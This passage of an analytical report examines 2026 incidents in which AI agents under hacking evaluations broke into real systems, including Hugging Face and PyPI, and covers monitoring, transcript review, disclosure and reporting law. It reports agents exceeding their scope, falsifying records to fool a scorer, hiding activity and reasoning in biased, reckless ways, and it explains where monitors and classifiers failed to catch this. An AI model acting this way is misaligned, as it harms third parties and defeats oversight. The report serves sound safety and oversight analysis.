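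Anthropic's new rules require verification before every evaluation but don't specify who must do it. The partner is the obvious choice because it built the environment, but it may repeat its own misunderstanding when it checks the network. A developer could ask for evidence of the configuration before each evaluation or have its own staff inspect it. Either would reduce the partner's independence only slightly, since confirming that a network is closed gives the developer no say in how the partner scores the model. In August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with its partners and how it sets expectations for isolation and handling credentials.

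## Human oversight while a test runs and afterwards

Besides checking the network before a test, people can oversee the test while the agent works or read the records afterwards. The earlier check can't show what the agent will do during the test.

Before a run starts, someone reviews and approves the task, the prompt and the network. Anthropic now also asks its partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand. The model studies the configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally, partners do this at length before an evaluation with hundreds or thousands of runs, because a short trial can miss rare failures.

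Live oversight means a person or program follows the run and can stop it. Of the three, only live oversight can prevent harm once an agent has begun to leave its scope. In the university test, a researcher watched each agent and could cut its connection.

In a retrospective review, people or programs read the transcripts of finished runs. Any harm has already happened by then, but the testers can still warn the organisations affected, tell them which credentials to replace, and correct the scores.

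### Why live oversight is difficult

The university test involved only a few agents, so people could watch them all. Most developers test on a much larger scale. Anthropic's first review of its past tests covered 141,006 runs. The seven runs involved in its incidents each included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. One person watching one agent at a time would need about 23 eight-hour shifts to watch even the twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, which had a median length of 15.4 hours.

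Approving every step would be even slower. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in the run that led to the malicious package, so reviewing each one for a minute would have taken a person more than 31 hours.

Step-by-step approval also changes what the test measures. The agent learns from each refusal that a route is closed, and it may take an approval as a sign that it is on the right track. The result then reflects the person's judgement as well as the agent's ability. That is acceptable when the aim is to find weaknesses, as it was when a security researcher at AISI approved each action on the copy of the institute's own platform. But it cannot show whether an agent can complete an intrusion without human help. A watcher who intervenes only when the agent leaves its scope largely avoids this problem, because runs that stay within scope are unaffected.

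Hacking tests are especially hard to monitor because testers have asked for behaviour that looks like an attack, and because the tests generate a lot of strange traffic. METR (2026) describes how human attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice partly because its own evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and often produce spurious errors. Testers have to spot a misbehaving agent amid the same heavy usage and errors.

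Filters designed for ordinary products don't solve this. Anthropic ran the cyber classifiers from three of its models on the transcripts of its three main incidents. All of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. In a real test, they would have stopped the agent before it did any useful work, as well as before it did anything wrong.

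Anthropic also tried the filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product. The filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, which the filter had instructions to allow. An attack on the intended target can look the same as an attack on a stranger's system, so a monitor needs information about which systems are in scope.

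### How the incidents came to light

| Case | Who noticed | How | Time since the first out-of-scope act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | AISI's security team | General security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers | About three days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, as seen by the victim | Hugging Face | AI-assisted sorting of its security data | Within two and a half days of the first disclosure of its data |
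| The same attack, as seen by the tester | OpenAI | An internal alert, followed by a comparison of evidence with Hugging Face | Nine days after that first disclosure |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | Anthropic | A review of past transcripts | Roughly three months for the earliest |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | A set of transcripts that its first review had missed | About seven months |

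Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents' last action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. This suggests that Hugging Face detected the intrusion no later than that time.

The AISI team running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, soon found the attempt on the open-source project, and ended every run within the hour. But AISI admits that its general monitoring detected the traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitoring specific to the evaluation. The alert depended on the traffic being unusual, so an agent that did the same things over ordinary connections might have continued for longer.

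OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the third. They had traced the first alert to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. The main failure in June was one of judgement, since the monitoring had raised an alert and people had investigated it.

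Who receives the alert probably matters. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. At AISI, the evaluation team was involved almost at once. People who know what a test is supposed to involve can more easily see that an agent is doing something else, although OpenAI's researchers might have misjudged the June alert too.

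Testers can't rely on victims to alert them to an agent's activity. When Anthropic published its July findings, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

Anthropic's cases went undetected for so long because nobody had searched the transcripts for them, although the transcripts had been available for months. Once Anthropic began its review in July, it identified three incidents by the next day.

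### Reviewing transcripts on a large scale

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is likely to miss rare problems, though it works well for common ones. Three of Anthropic's four incidents were each confined to a single run, and if a review covers one run in ten, it has a 90% chance of missing an incident like that.

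The July review was meant to cover every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had access, which included the January incident. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. The incident wasn't among the 141,006 runs reviewed, so reading those more carefully could not have revealed it. Network logs might have helped, since they record which machines connected to the internet, regardless of what the testers believed about the set-up.

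Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, along with many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments, and the logs of agents working for other agents. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9% of the total.
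2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for incidents.

The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the mistaken impression that the scan uncovered these incidents.

Finding the four known incidents again is some evidence that the method works, but four cases are too few to show how often it misses one. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The known cases may also be easier to find than unknown ones, since Anthropic designed the search after studying them. Transcripts that the first stage failed to flag received no further review. The result makes a large number of undiscovered incidents unlikely, but it can't rule out one or two.

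In a separate review of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. Retrospective reviews can catch near misses like these, so testers can fix the faults before an agent does damage through them.

OpenAI has also reviewed millions of past training and evaluation runs for misaligned behaviour. AISI used automated scanning and expert reading to review its 122 runs, and is auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an earlier systematic analysis of 6,390 transcripts, at a time when the institute was producing thousands, many of them dozens of pages long. That project looked mainly for refusals, faulty tools and typical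 ways models failed. Reviewers can find both problems with the score and out-of-scope actions in the same reading, provided they think to look for both.

METR reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It promised a more detailed update soon, but its list of posts up to 5 November doesn't include one. The finding is reassuring but provisional, especially since Anthropic's first search missed a case.

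### What testers now require during a run

Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI have all concluded that they need monitoring designed specifically for the tests. Their rules differ mainly in how much they leave to a person.

| Organisation | What the monitor looks for | What happens to the run | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal evaluations | Aggressive probing of the sandbox, escape attempts and unexpected internet access | The monitor blocks the action before it runs and ends the task | Respond to an alert |
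| Anthropic's evaluation partners | Breaches of the stated scope in the model's reasoning, actions or network activity | The monitor ends the exercise | Respond to an alert |
| AISI | Out-of-scope actions as they happen | The monitor can flag or block them | Not specified in AISI's incident report |
| OpenAI | Signs of misalignment in reasoning and actions, such as getting round security controls | Staff who receive a page can end it; OpenAI is working on automatic termination if they don't respond | Answer the most severe alerts at any hour |

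Anthropic requires its partners to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. The monitor needs this when a test permits internet access, because connecting to the internet is then not a violation in itself. Unless the testers have said what is allowed, the monitor can't distinguish an agent downloading a tool from one attacking the site that hosts it.

OpenAI's most important change is that it now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be enough under the new rule.

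Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent. Mythos 5 averaged between 30 and 90 actions per half hour in its PyPI run, and its malicious package was online for only about an hour. When testers can't undo an action, it is much safer for a program to block it first and a person to review it afterwards, as Anthropic does internally.

Testers also have a good reason to end the run after a block. Anthropic resumed its incident transcripts from points where the coding filter would have intervened. Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real company, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and ran into another block. Anthropic did only a few of these experiments. Still, an agent that has just tried to leave its scope shouldn't be trusted to continue, and testers would learn less from its later actions about how it behaves without interference.

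Anthropic reports that its blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, and OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but both companies already knew about the incidents when they strengthened their monitoring. A better test would use out-of-scope behaviour that the monitor's builders had never seen.

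Automatic stops can also distort the scores. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops an agent once in every 10,000 permitted actions. It would interrupt about 1% of runs that last 100 actions, but about 17% of runs that last 1,881 actions, as Mythos 5's did (1 − 0.9999¹⁸⁸¹). False alarms would lower scores most on long tasks. Testers can limit this by having someone check each stopped run. If the agent had stayed within its scope, they should repeat the run instead of counting it as a failure.

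## Reporting results and comparing developers

After correcting a score for cheating, false alarms and interrupted runs, testers have to publish it with enough detail for outsiders to compare it with other scores. Published results vary a good deal in how much detail they include. The table lists some of the main results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

| Model | Test | Reported by | Published conditions |
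|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | AISI | Ten runs for each checkpoint; up to 100 million tokens per run |
| Claude Mythos 5 | ExploitBench, CyberGym and real software, including Firefox | Anthropic | The system card marks whether a result comes from the version with cyber classifiers or the one without |
| GPT-6 Astra | CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Average success of 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
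| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | AISI | Twelve runs with cyber safeguards off; median of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168 |

AISI's reports are the closest thing to a common basis for comparing developers, because the institute runs several developers' models on the same ranges. Its report on Zero Energy gives most of the details needed to compare results, including the configuration mistake in the range.

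A developer's own system card is harder to use for comparisons because the developer chooses the tests and can change them. Anthropic changed some of its benchmarks between its June and July releases, so readers can compare Mythos 5 with Opus 5 only on the tests used for both.

The four developers share an outside tester, Irregular. Readers can compare its CyScenarioBench score for GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's score for Opus 5, but the two scores may measure different things even though the benchmark is the same.

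### When two scores are comparable

To compare two models, testers need to hold everything except the model constant:

- **Task version.** If AISI repairs the configuration mistake in Zero Energy, later scores on the range won't be comparable with the first ones.
- **Harness.** On the university network, GPT-5 scored almost three times as much in one harness as in another.
- **Budget.** Both models need the same limit on tokens and time.
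- **Success rule.** METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted runs with cheating.
- **Safeguards.** A filtered model and an unfiltered one are different products.

The report also has to identify the checkpoint of each model, because developers keep training models whose names stay the same.

A token limit can create a difference between models' scores, as a footnote in AISI's May 2026 update shows. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's short suite on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 did so on only five. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt. The original gap reflected how efficiently the two models worked, which matters for cost, but a reader could easily have concluded that GPT-5.5 was unable to do the sixth task.

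The same two models make a good test of the other conditions, because AISI ran both on The Last Ones, ten times each, and counted full completions. Someone comparing the models could pick any of these pairs:

| Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| April checkpoint, 3 of 10 | Earlier figure, 2 of 10 | Mythos Preview slightly ahead |
| April checkpoint, 3 of 10 | May figure, 3 of 10 | A tie |
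| Newer checkpoint, 6 of 10 | May figure, 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview finishes twice as often |

Every row uses the same range, tester and success rule. The rows differ in the Mythos Preview checkpoint and in GPT-5.5's figure, which changed for reasons the May update doesn't explain. The last row is the best comparison because both results come from one report, but with ten runs per model, the difference could be due to chance.

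AISI announced that it was using a newer checkpoint, but readers can miss this if somebody copies the numbers into a table under the name "Claude Mythos Preview" without the explanation. A date or version number in the model's name would identify the checkpoint wherever the score is copied. It would also let readers find out whether the tested checkpoint is the one that customers can use, which they can't learn from the score.

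Trends in results are easier to compare across organisations than the results themselves. AISI measures time horizons on hacking tasks and METR measures them on software tasks, so comparing a one-hour horizon from each would mean very little. AISI compared doubling times instead. It estimated that horizons on its own tasks had doubled every 4.7 months. Using METR's results at the same 80% success rate and over the same period, from late 2024, it got a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. The selection of models still differed slightly, but the similar doubling times are useful evidence about the trend.

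### How far behind are open-weight models?

Scores can also be compared by date to estimate how many months one group of models lags behind another. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, reported in August that AISI had found the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months in 2025.

The choice of measure accounts for some of the width of such a range. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten runs in July 2026. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, so by first completion the lag was about three months. By average steps, Kimi K3's 17 was closest to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so the lag was about five months. By completion rate, Kimi K3 had not yet caught up with the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview at all. (This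 assumes that AISI ran the three models with similar budgets.)

The lag between closed and open models matters because a developer can keep a closed model behind filters and withdraw access from people who misuse it, but nobody can recall published weights. The short estimate, based on when any open model first managed the attack, is therefore probably the better one for planning defences. The longer estimates are better for judging which laboratory builds the stronger models.

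Saturated tests distort all of these comparisons. Epoch AI found in June that scores on some older benchmarks were close to the maximum. Those benchmarks would have underestimated how far open models lag behind closed ones, because an open model only had to reach a ceiling that closed models had already hit.

### How quickly the incidents became public

Most of the developers involved disclosed the 2026 incidents fairly quickly once they knew about them, although these disclosures, unlike the publication of test scores, were not planned in advance.

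| Case | When the tester or developer learned of it | When it became public | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July at the latest | Preliminary statement by OpenAI, with a technical report on 26 August |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | 24 July | 30 July | Report by Anthropic |
| AISI's test on the open internet | 28 July | 4 August | Report by AISI |
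| OpenAI's model in Irregular's test | 29 July | 4 August | Update by OpenAI |
| Meta's model in Irregular's test | Late July | 6 August at the latest | Statement to journalists |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | August | September | Part of a longer assessment by Anthropic |
| Google's model in Irregular's test | Late July | 18 September | Statement after a report in *The Wall Street Journal* |

Google confirmed the break-ins only after a newspaper had reported them. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, about seven weeks before Google's confirmation. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged similar cases from the same partner. Google says it contacted the affected organisations, so they may have known much earlier than the public did.

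Meta reported its incident more quickly but in less detail, promising "a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (quoted in Maundrill, 2026, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*).

OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. It disclosed its link to the attack on Hugging Face within three days of discovering it. But *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report from 4 September that OpenAI's agents had hacked into a German website in May and used it as a message board. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had "kept it under wraps".

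These disclosure times are measured from when the company discovered the incident, so a developer that reviews few transcripts can appear to disclose quickly even if its incidents go unnoticed for months. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January, and Anthropic disclosed this within weeks of discovering it, but about eight months after it happened. A fair comparison needs the dates of both the incident and its discovery.

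Speed also made some accounts less accurate. A July story in Fortune (2026) describes how Hugging Face changed its account to clarify that nobody had hacked Modal itself. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction explaining that the models did not "escape" their testing environment. Both corrections came quickly and mattered to a company's reputation or to how capable the models seemed.

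Some security professionals suspect that the disclosures were partly advertising. Maundrill quotes Javvad Malik of the security firm KnowBe4, who describes a "game of one-upmanship" in which AI companies show off how powerful their models are. The companies had a financial interest in how investors saw them, since CFO Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both confidentially filed in June to go public. But advertising doesn't explain the details well. Anthropic stressed that its models had used basic techniques and found no complex vulnerabilities, and its September account made the behaviour look worse without making the models look more skilled.

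### How Anthropic revised its July account

Anthropic said in July that Claude had mistaken the real systems for simulations, and news outlets reported this explanation as fact. Axios, for instance, wrote that Mythos 5 had uploaded its package "believing it was part of a simulation".

In September, Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs, and said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. The later assessment combined a closer reading of the reasoning with resampling experiments, follow-up questions and interpretability analysis, which examines a model's internal activity while it works.

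The resampling gave the strongest evidence against the July account, and the other methods gave weaker evidence against it. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Because its statements about harm depended partly on the audience, they are poor evidence of what it had believed during the run. The interpretability results weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

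Anthropic's automated reviewers made much the same mistake as its staff. The company tested new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other two incidents the company had studied closely but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. More time alone would therefore not have been enough, since a reviewer who relies on the model's explanation can still reach the wrong answer.

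Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, but says it saw no sign of anything this severe in its pre-release testing.

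Anthropic kept part of its July account. It still thinks that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented the incidents. It also found no goal beyond completing the exercise in any of the four incidents, and considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. An isolation failure and an alignment failure can both cause the same break-in, but Anthropic's July description of the incidents as "closer to" an operational failure encouraged readers to choose one explanation over the other.

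OpenAI had a similar experience when outside investigators later disputed the motive its preliminary findings had given for the attack on Hugging Face. In both cases the developer had good evidence of which systems its agents had entered but weaker evidence of why. A first disclosure can report the actions within days and leave the motives open until someone has run experiments to test them.

Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the most serious incident. Publishing the transcript is more useful than a promise to be careful, because the July account had also been careful.

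### What outside reviewers could see and publish

On 29 July, investigators from METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI excluded everything else, including how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether its own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

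The review also drew almost all its data from one week, 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The review can therefore support conclusions about what the agents did that week, but it can't show whether the week was typical.

OpenAI originally planned for Wijk and colleagues to spend two days on site, but it invited them back twice. At first, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI said it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample selected that way would have been a bad basis for estimating how many agents took part. On the last visit, they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check this larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each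 one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

They could not run the unreleased research model that had done most of the damage, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. They therefore could not do the kind of resampling that had overturned Anthropic's July account, so the conclusions about motive rely more on what the agents wrote.

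The investigators also needed AI to read that much material. They used an estimated $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the records. That model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Having another developer's model repeat a sample of the analysis would have been safer, if OpenAI's confidentiality rules allowed it.

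METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, and the published review states where a redaction mattered. METR has worked under different terms in other reviews. Two of these concern Anthropic but not its hacking incidents: *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

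| Review | Access | Developer's rights over the text | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (August) | About 1,300 transcripts, the message-board records and conversations with nine researchers | Redaction of non-public information | Some context on how the main model was trained and used |
| Anthropic's risk report (October) | The internal report only | A veto over publication, and redaction of any part | Nothing |
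| AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research (November) | High access | Redaction of non-public information; METR could disclose that it had happened | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the strongest legal rights over the October review but used none of them. In November, METR had far more access but could publish much less of what it saw. A reviewer who sees only a finished report will come across few secrets, so the amount of redaction is a poor guide to how cooperative a developer has been. Readers of a heavily redacted review have to trust the reviewer's judgement, based on the reviewer's competence and independence.

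METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering several developers, acknowledges that METR's independence is limited because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This dependence led METR to include a "silent exit" option, presumably so that a company could withdraw without public notice, and to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. A reviewer that needs companies to invite it back has a reason to be tactful, however honest its staff are.

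Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four hacking incidents is broader than OpenAI's was. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic announced the agreement in September, so the first eight weeks would have ended in November at the latest if the work began promptly. Anthropic's own September assessment is still the main source on those incidents. Similarly, the main published analyses of the AISI case come from AISI and the two developers whose models went out of scope.

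In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company. Anthropic is also in early discussions about an evaluator role with Hugging Face, which has itself been affected by a test.

### What the reporting laws cover

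Developers disclosed the 2026 incidents voluntarily for the most part. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does require a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines four kinds of incident:

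1. someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
3. the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
4. a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

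The first three clearly don't cover the 2026 break-ins, because none of those break-ins is known to have hurt anyone or done damage on that scale. An AI agent can break into several companies and take their data without triggering any of the three.

The fourth category might cover the attack on Hugging Face, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not to elicit deception. But Wijk and colleagues found that when the agents reasoned about altering transcripts, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not a person. Lawyers could dispute whether deceiving a developer's scoring program counts as deceiving the developer, and whether the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's four incidents fit the category less well, because Claude didn't try to conceal what it had done. In AISI's test,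 Mythos 5 did hide its activity, but from a stranger on the internet, not from Anthropic.

SB 53 also places the reporting duty on developers, so AISI, a British government body, and Irregular, a testing company, don't have to report when a test they run goes wrong. If they tell the developer about the incident, the developer might have to report it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover any of these cases. It shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its final text largely follows California's, so it would probably also be unclear whether a break-in during a test meets the definition of a critical safety incident, and the deadline applies only if it does.

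A report might not reach the public either. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. This protects victims, keeps attack details private, and may make developers more willing to report doubtful cases. But another developer using the same faulty test would not learn about the fault from an unpublished report.

Members of Congress have proposed to go further, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). A bipartisan bill would make developers of the most powerful models submit them to independent security auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce. The proposed FRONTIER Act, whose sponsor Lori Trahan argued that safety can't run "on the honor system", would let the department suspend a model's development or deployment if it found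 an "imminent catastrophic risk".

An audit before release and an investigation after an incident serve different purposes. Common Dreams reports that two experts, Arnold and Llerena, want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and work with groups such as METR. Such a body could have asked the questions that OpenAI ruled out, including whether the company's safeguards had been adequate. Its reviewers also wouldn't need to be invited back.

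### How much detail to publish

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued for disclosure in August on the grounds that the public knew about the hacking failures only because the companies had chosen to reveal them. Later events have qualified this a little. Journalists reported Google's break-ins and the German website before the companies acknowledged them, and Hugging Face had detected its own intruder. But two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report had noticed nothing, and probably nobody outside Anthropic would have found those cases.

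Publication also helps other testers. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own transcripts, which uncovered a fault in a test that several developers were using. If OpenAI had not published, that test might have kept sending agents onto the internet. METR wants to make this kind of learning routine. According to The Decoder, it proposes that companies systematically log cases of agents acting against their intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

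Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It said its redactions to METR's November review were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is convenient for a company with competitors, but anyone who worries about how fast AI is advancing should also hesitate to publish information that would speed it up.

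Publishing a test can make its results less reliable too. OpenAI's agents learned from the published ExploitGym paper about the scoring check they tried to defeat. Published tasks can also end up in the training data of later models, which then reproduce the answers from memory.

These objections apply to publishing exploit details, task contents, scoring code, training methods and the identities of victims, but hardly at all to publishing the test conditions that make scores comparable. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that a developer ran a particular checkpoint twelve times with its filters off and a limit of 100 million tokens, or that two of the successful runs involved cheating. SB 53 already lets large developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the safety documents they must publish, but requires them to describe the kind of information they removed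 and justify removing it. Developers could apply the same rule to their intrusion test reports now, and give the withheld material to a reviewer who is free to say whether it supports the published score.
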